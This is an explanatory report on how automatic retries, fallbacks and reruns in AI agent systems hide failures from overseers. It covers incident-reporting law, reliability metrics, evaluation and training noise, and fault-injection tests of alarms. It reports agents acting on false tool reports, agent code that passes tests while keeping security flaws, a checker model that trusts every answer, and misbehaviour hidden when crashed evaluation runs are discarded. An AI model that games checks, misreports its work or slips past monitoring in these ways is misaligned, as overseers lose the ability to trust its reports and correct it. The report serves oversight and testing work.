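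A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A successful retry is not a serious incident, but a repair can cause one. Suppose a hiring agent regenerates its settings and loses a rule that prevented it from rejecting applicants because of their age. Every task would appear to succeed, but the provider could still have a serious incident to report.

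*Article 73*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also bars a provider investigating a serious incident from altering the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes before it has informed the authorities. The rule doesn't mention automatic repairs, but a harness that keeps restarting processes and replacing files could destroy evidence of the causes while the provider is still writing its report. Providers should therefore be able to suspend such repairs, or at least copy everything first, as soon as they suspect a serious incident.

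One EU reporting duty is clearly in force for providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones. The law firm Cooley confirms that the new regulation left the duties for general-purpose models unchanged. They have applied since August 2025, and the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Ezell and colleagues quote a 2025 draft of the accompanying code of practice, under which providers would be asked to report the chain of events behind an incident "as far as it is reconstructable". If a repair deletes the evidence, people can reconstruct less of that chain.

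**California.** The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three require actual harm:

- death or injury after someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them
- harm from a catastrophic risk, such as a model's help with a biological weapon
- death or injury after people lose control of a model

The fourth does not require harm, but it covers only a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Retrying a failed call is not deception in this sense. If a developer's safety monitor crashed for an hour and then restarted, the developer would have nothing to report unless one of the four kinds of incident occurred during that hour. This narrowness was at least partly deliberate, as an analysis by the California State Assembly notes that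 amendments limited some categories to incidents that result in harm.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says New York amended its frontier AI law to align it with California's. A harmless repaired failure would therefore probably fall outside New York's law too. The main difference is New York's 72-hour reporting deadline, which PolicyRisk says starts when the developer determines, or reasonably believes, that an incident occurred.

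Both states ask for the same four things in a report: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model (IRMI lists these for New York). Neither asks for the cause, the silence time, or who noticed the incident.

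## Counting repaired failures and setting alarms on them

A team that records every repair can count the repairs and find problems that the usual measures of reliability miss. The success rate is the share of operations that succeed. Mean time between failures is the average running time from one failure to the next. Both measures count a call that worked on its third attempt the same as one that worked on its first. If a team adds retries to an unreliable service, both figures improve even though the service itself is no more reliable.

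The two figures still describe what users experience, so they are worth keeping. An overseer needs other figures to measure how much work the recovery code is doing.

| Measure | How to calculate it | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| First-attempt failure rate | Operations whose first attempt failed, divided by all operations | Retries in a lower layer that nobody counts |
| Attempts per success | All attempts, divided by successful operations | An average over many tools, which can hide one bad tool |
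| Fallback share | Results from a fallback, divided by all results | A fallback that labels its output as the main path's, as in Wu's weekly review job |
| Regenerated files | Number of memory, settings and working files the harness replaced, listed by name | Files created on a first run, if the harness counts them too |
| Silence time | Time from the start of a failure until a person learns of it | Failures that nobody has noticed yet |

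Wu suggests that teams report percentiles of silence time, such as the time within which people noticed half of the failures and the time within which they noticed nine-tenths. A team that stops looking for failures will find only the obvious ones, so its silence times may get shorter. The percentiles therefore need to be reported with how much the team looked for failures.

Attempts are easy to undercount when several layers retry. Pydantic's framework for building agents allows retries at more than one layer, and Microsoft's *Resiliency and Retry* describes several such layers in PyRIT, a security-testing tool. If a client library makes up to three attempts per call and the harness makes up to three calls, one operation can involve nine requests, but the harness counts only three. Attempts should be counted at the lowest layer and grouped by operation.

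### What three attempts do to a failure rate

Suppose each attempt fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, and the harness makes up to three attempts. The operation fails only if all three do, so the visible failure rate is *p* × *p* × *p*, or *p*³. Here is the effect on 10,000 operations a day:

| | *p* = 2% | *p* = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Operations whose first attempt fails | 200 | 2,000 |
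| Operations that fail after three attempts | 0.08 | 80 |
| Visible failure rate | 0.0008% | 0.8% |
| Attempts per success, 1 ÷ (1 − *p*) | 1.02 | 1.25 |

An alarm set at 1% does not go off in either column, even though first-attempt failures grow tenfold. It would go off only when *p* passed 21.5%, the cube root of 1%. Visible failures rise quickly around that point, and doubling *p* from 20% to 40% multiplies them by eight, to 6.4%. The retries also send the service about 22% more requests when it may already be struggling.

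### When failures arrive together

During an overload, for example, the attempts are not independent. If each further attempt has a chance *q* of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the visible failure rate is *p* × *q*².

| First-attempt failure rate | Independent retries (*q* = *p*) | Retries fail half the time (*q* = 50%) | Retries always fail (*q* = 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.0008% | 0.5% | 2% |
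| 20% | 0.8% | 5% | 20% |

Correlated failures hurt users more, but they are easier to notice. At a first-attempt failure rate of 20%, the 1% alarm goes off in both correlated cases. The worst surprise comes from a service whose everyday faults are independent but whose rare large fault is correlated. Retries fix nearly everything for months, then stop helping when the whole service goes down. AWS describes retries as insurance against occasional, uncorrelated faults.

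*Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?* (2026), a study of agents that write database queries, describes a run in which failures clustered. The study gave a DeepSeek model four versions each of 401 tasks. About 1,000 results into the run, the model provider began refusing requests because it was receiving too many. The error rate was 0.2% over the first 1,000 results, 31% over the next 200 and 100% after that. The harness did not retry after this error, and refused requests fail instantly, so the run finished early and exited normally.

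The run lost 29% of its results, but 279 of the 401 tasks kept all four. If each version had failed independently, only about 100 tasks would have (0.71⁴ is about 25%). The losses were concentrated in fewer tasks because the harness ran each task's four versions close together, so the outage hit them all at once. The 29% average matches neither the loss rate during the outage nor the rate during the rest of the run, so a team should calculate its rates over short periods as well as whole runs.

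### How an unnoticed repair uses up the spare

Suppose a harness can use either of two model providers and switches automatically when one fails. Each provider fails on average once every 1,000 hours.

If nobody notices the first failure, the agent has both providers for an average of 500 hours, since either one can fail, and then the remaining one for another 1,000, so it loses service after an average of 1,500 hours.

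Now suppose people notice each failure and fix it in an average of 10 hours. The second provider fails before the first is back only about once in 101 times (10 ÷ 1,010). Each round lasts about 510 hours, made up of 500 with both providers and nearly 10 with one. The agent therefore loses service after about 101 rounds, or 51,500 hours. In general, if *M* is the average time to a provider's failure and *R* the average time from a failure to its repair:

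average time until both are down = 3*M*/2 + *M*²/(2*R*)

*R* includes the time before anyone noticed the failure, which made up most of the total for Wu's silent failures. If the fix takes 10 hours and noticing takes 100, the average falls from 51,500 hours to about 6,000. If noticing takes 1,000 hours, the average is about 2,000, hardly better than never fixing anything.

The formula assumes that the providers fail independently and at a constant rate, that the switch always works, that a repair fully restores the failed provider, and that repair times vary randomly around their average. Agent systems violate most of these assumptions. Two providers may rent machines from the same cloud company, and a bug in the harness affects requests to both. After a switch, the remaining provider handles all the requests, which is how Wu's fallback provider ran out of quota. A fallback that has been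 unused for months may already be broken.

If a shared fault disables both providers once every 10,000 hours, the average falls from 51,500 hours to about 8,400. With the same fault but no repairs, it would be about 1,300 hours, so noticing the first failure still makes the average about six times longer. Because a shared fault changes the result so much, the formula is better for comparing designs than for predicting when one will fail.

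### Test runs that crash and start again

Safety teams test agents before release by running them on many tasks and scoring what they do. When a test run crashes, the testing software may discard it and start another. This is also an automatic repair, and it can hide misbehaviour.

In a hypothetical example, a team makes 1,000 runs, and 50 of them crash. The agent misbehaves in 20% of the crashed runs (10 cases) and 1% of the others (9.5 cases), for an overall rate of 1.95%. The team reruns the 50 and scores only the replacements, which misbehave at the same 1% rate as the other runs. It therefore reports a rate of about 1% and misses the 10 cases in the crashed runs, about half of the original total.

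A difficult task can cause both bad behaviour and crashes. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) points out that an agent that struggles with a task runs for longer, which gives a service fault more time to interrupt it. Replacing only the interrupted runs would therefore replace difficult ones and raise the score. The study's rule is to discard the whole set of tasks and start again if a technical failure prevents any task from finishing.

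That rule helps when one outside event, such as a host failure, stops whichever runs are still going. It would not help in the illustration, because a set that finishes contains no crashed runs, so the team would still report about 1%.

By default, Inspect, a testing tool from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), stops an evaluation at the first error. UK AISI's *inspect eval-retry* says that it does not retry individual samples unless the user asks. UK AISI's *Handling Errors* warns that retries can shift the results. Inputs that trigger a bug in the agent get extra attempts and may succeed more often. Inspect keeps the original errors in the log, and the documentation advises users to check whether retried samples scored differently from the rest.

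This check is useful but would miss the problem in the illustration, where the replacements behaved normally. To find it, the team would have to review what the agent did before each crash.

Inspect can also tolerate errors in a set share of samples, such as 10%, but it applies this limit only after any retries. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of crashing and Inspect allowed three retries, only 6.25% of samples (0.5⁴) would count as errors, and the evaluation would pass.

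Testing software can also retry without the researchers' knowledge. *No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) measured how often agents damage a business database. The harness Khurdi had adopted reran a whole test up to five times after any error, with a fresh random seed each time, and kept only the last run. Khurdi calls this "hidden resampling" and switched it off. An audit of the harness and Khurdi's own code then found 76 places that handled errors. In 24 of them, only someone reading the source code could have learned of the error.

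Khurdi kept the runs that ended in errors and used them to calculate an upper bound on the damage rate. On one task, DeepSeek-V3.2 did no damage in 16 runs, but six of those runs had stopped with an error before changing anything. Counting all six as damage gives an upper bound of 6 in 16. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) similarly counts runs that remain unscorable after a rerun, first as failures and then as successes. In the illustration, this method would put the misbehaviour rate between 0.95% and 5.95%, a range that includes the true figure.

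### How much noise agent tests contain

Faults in the testing infrastructure were common in several 2026 tests. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined Terminal-Bench, a widely used test of command-line tasks. Before analysing why agents failed, they removed the roughly 27% of trials that ended in infrastructure errors such as sandbox crashes and provider interruptions.

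*Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests agents on making programs faster, accounts for every run of its eight main agents. It lists 768 scored runs, 215 that ended in API failures, 108 that the infrastructure cancelled and 26 with other faults. The 215 runs include only API failures that remained after the software had used up its retries, so the number of failed calls was higher.

Other teams lost far fewer runs. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) reports coverage (scored runs divided by planned runs) of 100% for the main test and 99.47% for the additional experiments. AGIBenchmark scored all 1,080 of its runs. At least some kinds of test can therefore avoid losing many runs, and readers need the coverage figure to know which kind they are looking at.

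The final score may not reveal such faults. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on a coding test and found that a score based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they used. A fault that lowers an agent's score by two points could easily be mistaken for chance variation. Some faults have a larger effect. Buchanan and colleagues cite an earlier audit by Z.ai in which repairing the test environments alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%.

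### Whose failure was it?

A team that separates infrastructure faults from an agent's failures has to decide which is which, and mistakes in either direction distort the result.

*MANGO Arena* (2026) had models run companies in a simulated supply chain. When a call to a model failed, the simulation ordered nothing for that company and logged a rule violation. This happened in 22 of 288 calls to DeepSeek and in 8 calls to another model, Luna. Luna's failures came from a limit of 20 requests a minute and stopped once the software stayed within it. In a later round, seven calls to DeepSeek still failed because the model used its entire limit of 12,000 output tokens on hidden reasoning and never wrote an answer.

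Luna did not cause the rate limit, but DeepSeek was arguably responsible for its seven empty answers. The study now records failed calls separately from violations and recommends that others report how often an agent "never decided". Researchers can then publish a number without first deciding whether the agent caused each failure.

An agent can also be scored as failing when it honestly reports a fault it didn't cause. In *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026), a simulated robot's vision service went offline. The agent answered that its vision was down, and the test scored this as a failure. The researchers now treat such runs as inconclusive and repeat them. This is a fair way to measure the agent's skill, but an overseer would want to keep the original runs because they show how the agent reports a fault.

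Generous rerun rules can hide failures that the agent caused. *HippoCamp* (2026) reruns an agent after an empty answer, unreadable output or a timeout, any of which the agent may have caused. *InfraBench* (2026), which tests agents on managing computer infrastructure, retries an attempt only if a fault occurs before the agent starts work. After that, an agent "cannot earn a retry by breaking its own environment". If the damage is so bad that the scoring program cannot run, the attempt scores zero. This is the better default for a safety test, because the test should catch destructive agents.

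A team can check how much any rule it chooses affects its results. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) counts reruns and exclusions for each agent, then recalculates the results after adding back the runs excluded because of the simulated user. No agent's rates changed by more than 0.8 points. This calculation requires keeping the discarded runs. *SWE-PolyVision* (2026) archives both the failed attempt and its replacement.

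### Runs dropped from training

Developers also train agents on the agents' own runs through reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely when it earns a high score. A badly handled fault during this training affects the agent as well as the measurement. *Belayer* (2026), which presents a system for recovering from such faults, notes that a failure in the environment can change what a training example means, not just delay it.

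The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes training runs for a coding model that kept collapsing or improving very little. The developers spent considerable effort adjusting the learning algorithm before an audit found that about 16% of early runs contained at least one sandbox failure. Some runs timed out because the disks were nearly full. In others, wrong settings caused the scoring program to reverse the result, so the model could lose reward for correct work. After repairs, the error rate fell below 2%, and collapses became about ten times rarer.

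One remedy is to leave faulty runs out of training, as *ClawGym II* (2026) does when a sandbox fails. But an agent that runs arbitrary code can cause the crash itself. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) counts a crash as the agent's failure unless the server reports the fault as its own, and acknowledges that these reports can be wrong. If a crash that the agent caused is wrongly attributed to the server, the run is left out and training does nothing to discourage the behaviour.

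Nobody can tell how often this happened, because the team did not log how many runs it excluded. The paper calls this a gap. The missing count matters because stabilising the servers had a large effect. Similar training runs levelled off at a score near 47 beforehand and reached 73 to 74 afterwards. A daily count of excluded runs would take almost no effort and would show whether the number rose as the agent learned.

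### Alarms on level and on change

Amazon tracks overall retry rates and alerts its teams when retries become frequent. AWS explains that a service can go months with few retries, then start retrying heavily in conditions no one has tested.

AWS gives no threshold, but a team can work one out from its own records. In the example with 10,000 operations a day and a 2% first-attempt failure rate, the daily failure count averages 200. If faults are independent, it usually varies by about 14. An alarm at 250 would rarely go off by chance and would catch a rise to 3% on the first day. Real faults tend to cluster, so the team should check how much the count varied over several past weeks and may need a higher limit.

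An alarm with a fixed limit can miss a sudden change in a tool that rarely fails. If a tool's first-attempt failure rate jumps from 0.1% to 1%, something has clearly changed, but the rate is still well below a limit of 2.5%. An alarm on change can catch the jump because it compares each tool's failure rate with that tool's recent rate.

If the team compares the failure rate only with last week's, growth of 3% a week will look like ordinary variation every time, even though the rate will more than quadruple in a year. The team should also compare the rate with a fixed baseline, such as its value when people last reviewed the system. A sudden fall should also trigger an alarm, since the recording code may have stopped working.

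Some repairs are too rare for a rate to mean much:

- If the harness regenerates a memory or settings file, it should open a ticket every time.
- If the agent is running on its last spare, the harness should tell someone at once, because every hour of delay adds to *R* in the redundancy formula.
- Silence time is known only after someone notices a failure, so it belongs in a monthly review.

Most of the other alarms can be tickets as well.

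### A budget for repaired failures

Teams that run online services often agree on an error budget, the number of failures they will accept in a given period. Once they use it up, they stop adding features and work on reliability. A team running AI agents can set a similar budget for repaired failures.

Suppose the invoice company sets a monthly budget for failed first attempts at 3% of its 300,000 operations, or 9,000 failures. At the usual failure rate of 2%, it uses 6,000 of the 9,000. At 4%, the budget runs out on day 23, and at 20%, on day 5. The company decides beforehand what to do when the budget runs out. For example, the agent gets no new tools and no higher approval limit until engineers have found the cause.

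Adding retries does not save any of this budget, because the budget counts first attempts. The team has to fix the underlying fault or send the service fewer requests. People could still be tempted to redefine what counts as a failure, so somebody outside the team should approve changes to the definition.

Each important service needs its own budget for repaired failures. If the whole system shared one, a web-search tool that often times out could use up most of it, while a much smaller rise in database faults went unnoticed. Repairs that affect a safeguard should have a budget of zero.

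## Testing that failures reach a person

If a team's budget for failed safeguards shows no failures for six months, either no safeguard has failed or the code that should report the failures is broken. The dashboard looks the same in both cases. To find out, the team has to make a safeguard fail on purpose and see whether the right person hears about it.

### Guards that passed because they did nothing

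Wu's assistant checked its own rules every day by running short pieces of code from a settings file. In 67 of these checks, the code was in a different field from the one the program read. For months, the program ran empty code instead, which raised no error, so it recorded a pass.

Wu tests every new check by breaking whatever it should protect, confirming that the check fails, and then undoing the damage. Wu found the problem when one new check still passed even though Wu had broken what it was supposed to protect. The same kind of testing exposed checks that searched the code for a phrase and found it in their own text.

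A watchdog, a script that monitors other programs, stopped running when it encountered a malformed character and stayed down for seven days because nothing was monitoring it. In a related case, an old version of the Mac's command shell disabled the alarm that a watchdog used to report its own errors.

The nine-hour gateway outage got past three alarms. Deliberately switching off the gateway could have exposed the faults in all three, but only at night. On a weekday afternoon, the night-time filter would have let the alerts through, and the alarm with that filter would have appeared to work.

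### A test for each alarm

Engineers call this kind of deliberate damage fault injection. To test whether a fault reaches a person, a team can follow five steps:

1. Write down which record the fault should leave, who should hear about it, and how soon.
2. Cause the fault and confirm that it happened.
3. Measure the time until that person knows.
4. Restore the system and check that it works normally.
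5. Keep the test and run it again after any change to the model, the harness or the alerts.

Testers should make their prediction before the test because almost any result can look acceptable afterwards. An engineer who finds a log line after searching for twenty minutes may call that a success, even though only someone who knew about the test would have searched. The clock should stop when the person reads the alert, since the software may have sent it hours earlier.

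For the invoice agent, with the repairs from the decision table in place, the predictions might look like this:

| Fault | Record it should leave | Who should hear, and when |
|---|---|---|
| One read of the purchase orders times out | Both attempts, with the original error | Nobody. The daily count of failed first attempts rises by one |
| The database returns 600 of 1,200 invoices | The length of the list, the independent count, and the decision to withhold the list | The engineer, from a ticket, by 09:00 |
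| Somebody deletes the memory file | The missing file, the list of disputed suppliers marked "unknown", and the hold on approvals | The engineer, from a ticket, by 09:00 |

The timeout test fails if it pages anyone. To test the alarm on the number of timeouts, the team can make an extra 1% of the day's 10,000 operations time out. This raises the day's timeouts from the usual 200 to about 300, which should set off an alarm with a threshold of 250.

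The incomplete list needs two tests. In the easier one, the team removes items from the list but leaves the independent count unchanged. In the harder one, the database also returns a wrong count, as an overloaded database might. This second test shows whether the count comes from a source other than the database.

Deleting the memory file could well reveal a hidden failure. The harness now handles an unreadable file correctly, but a missing file looks the same as it would on the agent's first night, so older code may create a blank one without opening a ticket. Bernstein's *Chaos engineering*, the manual for a program that coordinates coding agents, includes drills for a disappearing file, a full disk, and an agent that dies in the middle of a task.

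AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance* recommends that teams inject faults at least monthly and write down beforehand which fallback should start, how much worse the service may get, and how long recovery may take. A system could meet all of those criteria without alerting anyone, so teams should also specify whom it must alert.

The test should also use the real people and alerts. *Game Days for Agents* (tianpan.co, 2026) describes scheduled exercises with the usual on-call staff, dashboards and escalation paths. But engineers who expect an alert at two o'clock will answer it faster than usual, so the measured delay will be shorter than in a real failure. Telling them the week but not the hour would make the measurement more accurate.

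### Confirming that the fault happened

An injected fault doesn't always occur. The experiments in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) included two faults that took effect only when the agent called a particular tool. The researchers chose tools that the known solution to each task required, but one fault still occurred in only 71% of its trials and the other in 74%. Across all conditions, with and without faults, the researchers had to exclude 226 of 1,920 trials.

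An alarm test can mislead the team if the fault never occurs. If the agent doesn't open the memory file that night, no alarm goes off, and the team may wrongly conclude that the alarm failed. If the team predicted that nobody would be alerted, the test passes even though the alarm was never tested.

One successful test is also weak evidence when a model's choices affect the result. If misses are independent, an alarm that misses one fault in ten will still catch ten in a row about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), but it will catch 30 in a row only about 4% of the time. Running 30 tests is practical when software can inject the faults overnight, but hardly practical when each test wakes an engineer. The team can stop most tests once a ticket is created and include the engineer in a few.

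### ReliabilityBench

Researchers have built several tools that inject faults into agents, mostly to measure whether the agent still finishes its task. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) wrapped each of the agent's tools in code that sometimes replaced the tool's response with an error, or with incomplete or outdated data. Agents built on Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, both now old models, worked on 20 tasks such as booking the cheapest flight. Ordinary code then checked the final state, for example whether the booking was confirmed in the right name.

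The 1,280 runs also tested reworded instructions. In 320 of them, Gupta compared types of fault, with 80 runs for each:

| Faults injected | Successful runs out of 80 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Timeouts only | 79 | 98.75% |
| Partial responses only | 78 | 97.5% |
| A mixture | 77 | 96.25% |
| Rate limits only | 75 | 93.75% |

Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most damage, but the best and worst results differ by only four runs. The ranking may also mislead overseers. Agents that hit a rate limit sometimes abandoned the task, which a user is likely to notice. But a partial response looks like an ordinary one, and the benchmark doesn't include partial responses in its count of "faults encountered".

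The good score on partial data is probably partly due to the tasks, since an agent can often book a meeting without a complete list. *AgentCheck* (2026) tested five agent setups on 12 types of fault, with ten tests of each. The setups passed an average of 8.6 to 10 tests, depending on the fault, when a tool failed to run properly, but 4.2 to 5.2 when the tool returned bad data. These results fit better with those from Kaynar and colleagues' testbed of real files and databases.

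A high score on ReliabilityBench also doesn't show whether anyone would hear of the faults. An agent that retries four times without reporting it gets the same score as one that reports every attempt.

### MAS-FIRE

In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at what happens between the fault and the result. They injected 15 types of fault into three multi-agent systems. One system writes code, another answers questions about tables, and the third shops on a simulated website. They injected the faults by changing the agents' prompts, rewriting their outputs on the way to other agents or tools, and duplicating or misdirecting their messages.

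Their robustness score is the share of tasks a system can normally solve that it still solves with the fault. In the table system, where one agent checks another's answers, the researchers told the checking agent to trust every answer and then inserted errors. The system scored 70.61% with DeepSeek-V3 but only 6.32% with the generally stronger GPT-5, because GPT-5 followed the instruction to trust every answer more closely. A team that changes the model behind a monitor should therefore repeat its tests, even if the new model is stronger overall.

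Jia and colleagues also measured an "occurrence rate", the share of faulty runs in which the system detected something abnormal and responded. When they inserted invented facts into the code-writing system, its built-in mechanisms responded in 5.5% of runs with DeepSeek-V3 and 42.2% with GPT-5.

The occurrence rate is closer to what an overseer needs than a success rate, but a high rate doesn't always mean the system noticed the fault. When the three systems were instructed to trust everything, the paper gave them all an occurrence rate of 100% for responses based on their prompts, on the grounds that changing a prompt always triggers such a response. Two of the systems solved none of their usual tasks in those runs.

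Neither tool measures whether a person finds out. A team can add that figure itself:

share of faults that reach a person = faults the right person learned of in time ÷ faults that actually occurred

A harness that repairs 99% of injected faults but reports none of the serious ones would do very well on ReliabilityBench and score zero on this measure. The team should exclude from the measure any faults that nobody needs to know about, such as a single timeout.

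### When the agent corrects itself too late

When a test checks for an error also affects the result. In one *SSCBench* test (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026), an airline's booking tool reported that it had changed a reservation when it had not. The agent relied on the false report in 101 of 141 runs. In 27 of those 101 runs, it looked up the unchanged booking only afterwards, and by the end of 26 of those 27, it no longer claimed that the change had worked.

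Someone who read only the end of those 26 transcripts would see that the agent had caught the problem, but not that it had first acted on the false report or passed it on, perhaps to the customer. He and his colleagues recommend recording separately whether the agent avoided the error, whether it later revised its conclusion, and whether anyone repaired the effects.

They also tried automatic ways to find the runs in which an agent had relied on a fault. One method flagged none of 40 fault-free runs, but it flagged 29 of 32 runs in which the agent had met the fault without relying on it. The method would therefore be decent at detecting faults but poor at measuring the harm they cause.

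Testing in advance is most useful for faults that are hard to find afterwards. AgentChaos, which has 65 fault settings, alters the model's responses rather than the tools' responses. Its developers report that truncated and empty responses spread silently through a system, and that diagnoses of truncation were correct only 4.3% of the time.

### What passing tests leave out

A passing test shows only that the system coped with what the test contained. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, the September 2026 study of security flaws, researchers at Tampere University gave 150 programming tasks to seven agent frameworks, all running GPT-4o-mini, and got 1,030 usable results. They looked for code that passed the available functional checks but failed a security scan or scored high on a list of risk signs. Manual review confirmed 170 of the 252 candidates.

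In one case, the agent had to repair code that passed outside input to the computer's command line. It added a length check and renamed some variables but left the dangerous call in place. The tests passed because they used only harmless input.

Of the 170 cases, the agent left out a necessary protection in 82, introduced a new flaw in 52, and added a protection that an attacker could get around in 36. These cases are 16.5% of the results, but this isn't a general rate, because the researchers chose many of the tasks to find more examples of particular flaws and used one fairly weak model.

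Some of the frameworks had a second agent review the code, but it rarely flagged the flaw in the 170 confirmed cases. Those cases exclude any flaw that a reviewer caught and corrected, which weakens them as evidence against reviewers. On 26 tasks, at least three frameworks produced the same type of flaw, which is more worrying. This may be because they used the same model, though they also shared tasks and prompts. A team that has one copy of a model check another's work should test the checker with errors that the model is known to make.

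### Faults that nobody imagined

People can inject only the faults they think of. The audit could not have fully caught any of Wu's first 15 incidents, mostly because nobody had thought to check for their causes. Wu also found that for 13 of the 15, the guards added after the incident would at least largely stop the same kind of failure if it came back. Wu concludes that an audit prevents repeats but doesn't predict new failures.

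The zero is weak evidence of how many failures the audit catches overall, because the collection leaves out any failure that the audit caught at once. The 13 is a judgement by Wu and Claude, who had built the guards themselves, and it includes guards that would block only half of a recurrence.

In a separate, stronger test, Wu's team sabotaged the system in 16 ways, ten copied from past incidents and six aimed at suspected blind spots. The guards missed some of the sabotage on the first run and caught all 16 kinds only after the team added more guards. The final result shows that the guards work against these 16 kinds of sabotage, but not how well they would work against others.

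A team can cover more faults by injecting effects instead of causes. An overload, a bug or a wrong page limit can all cut the invoice list short, and so can causes that nobody has imagined. One test that gives the harness a truncated list checks how it handles all of them. Injecting effects won't help with a fault whose effect is also unforeseen.

Software can also generate test cases that people would not think of, a technique called fuzzing. *FLARE* (2026) applies it to systems of several agents. According to the paper, this is hard because agent systems rarely have a precise specification, so a program cannot easily check whether an odd result is wrong, and because the number of possible behaviours is enormous.

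### Alarms that work when the system doesn't

An alarm should not depend on the system it monitors, a rule Wu adopted after the gateway outage. If the invoice company's alerts go out by email, the alert about a broken email server needs a different route, such as a phone call from a separate service. The two routes can still share a weakness. Both of Wu's channels, for example, had the same night-time filter. The team should therefore test the second route with the first one switched off.

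Some failures stop a program from sending anything. To catch these, the program can send a regular signal while it works, and a separate system can raise the alarm when the signal doesn't arrive. Wu's watchdog now updates a file each time it runs, and an independent job checks the file's age. The invoice harness could signal another computer when it finishes for the night. If no signal had arrived by 05:00, an hour before the payments go out, that computer would call the engineer.

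The signal is of little use if a working part of the program can send it while the rest is stuck. The company could plant a fake invoice every night from an invented supplier on the disputed list, and have the harness send the signal only if the agent held that invoice. On the original invoice night, the blank memory file would have removed the invented supplier along with the real ones. The agent would have approved the fake invoice, the harness would have sent no signal, and the engineer's phone would have rung at 05:00. If the fake invoice is always the last of the day, the test also catches an invoice list that has lost its second half. The payment system must refuse to pay the fake invoice.

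The computer that waits for the signal can also fail, and so can any computer added to watch it. A person therefore has to withhold the signal deliberately, perhaps once a month, and see whether the phone rings.

Regularly reading real output catches some failures that no alarm was built to detect. Wu reads output for half an hour each week and checks the same four things: needless alerts, late messages, how much useful information the messages contain, and the quality of the replies. Wu also has a model criticise the previous day's output. The model has found real faults, including a fabrication and two bugs in itself, but it once reported a truncation that had never happened. A model that reviews output needs the same sabotage tests as any other guard. Human readers need testing too, and a team can occasionally put a known error in a report they review, as long as nobody else acts on that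 report.

### Testing on the live system

Many engineers inject faults into working systems, even though this can cause the harm that the test should prevent. *A Chaos Engineering System for Live Analysis and Falsification of Exception-handling* (2018) describes chaos engineering as injecting faults into a production system to test claims about its resilience. Netflix's ChaosMonkey, for example, shuts down servers at random to check that the system replaces them. One advantage of testing in production is that nobody has to build a realistic copy of the system.

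Waiting for faults to happen naturally is a poor alternative. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) notes that many are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to study that way.

Testing on a copy is safer, but the copy can differ from the live system in ways that affect the result. Several of Wu's failures came from differences between the Linux machine used for development and the Mac that ran the assistant. One fix, tested only on the development machine, was deployed broken twice in a day.

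The invoice company can do most of its testing on a copy of the agent connected to the real alerting system, so that a simulated fault reaches an engineer. It can then repeat a few tests on the live system, starting with a read timeout. Before deleting the live memory file, it should save a copy, suspend the 06:00 payments, limit the agent to test invoices, and have someone ready to stop the test.

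Test faults also need a label, or they will count against the budget for repaired failures and confuse people who later investigate failures. The injector in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) adds a header to every response it alters. The model and the alerting code should not see such a label, because either might treat a labelled fault differently from a real one.

Engineers who know about the tests may dismiss a real alert as another drill. The safest rule is to respond to every alert before asking whether it was a test.
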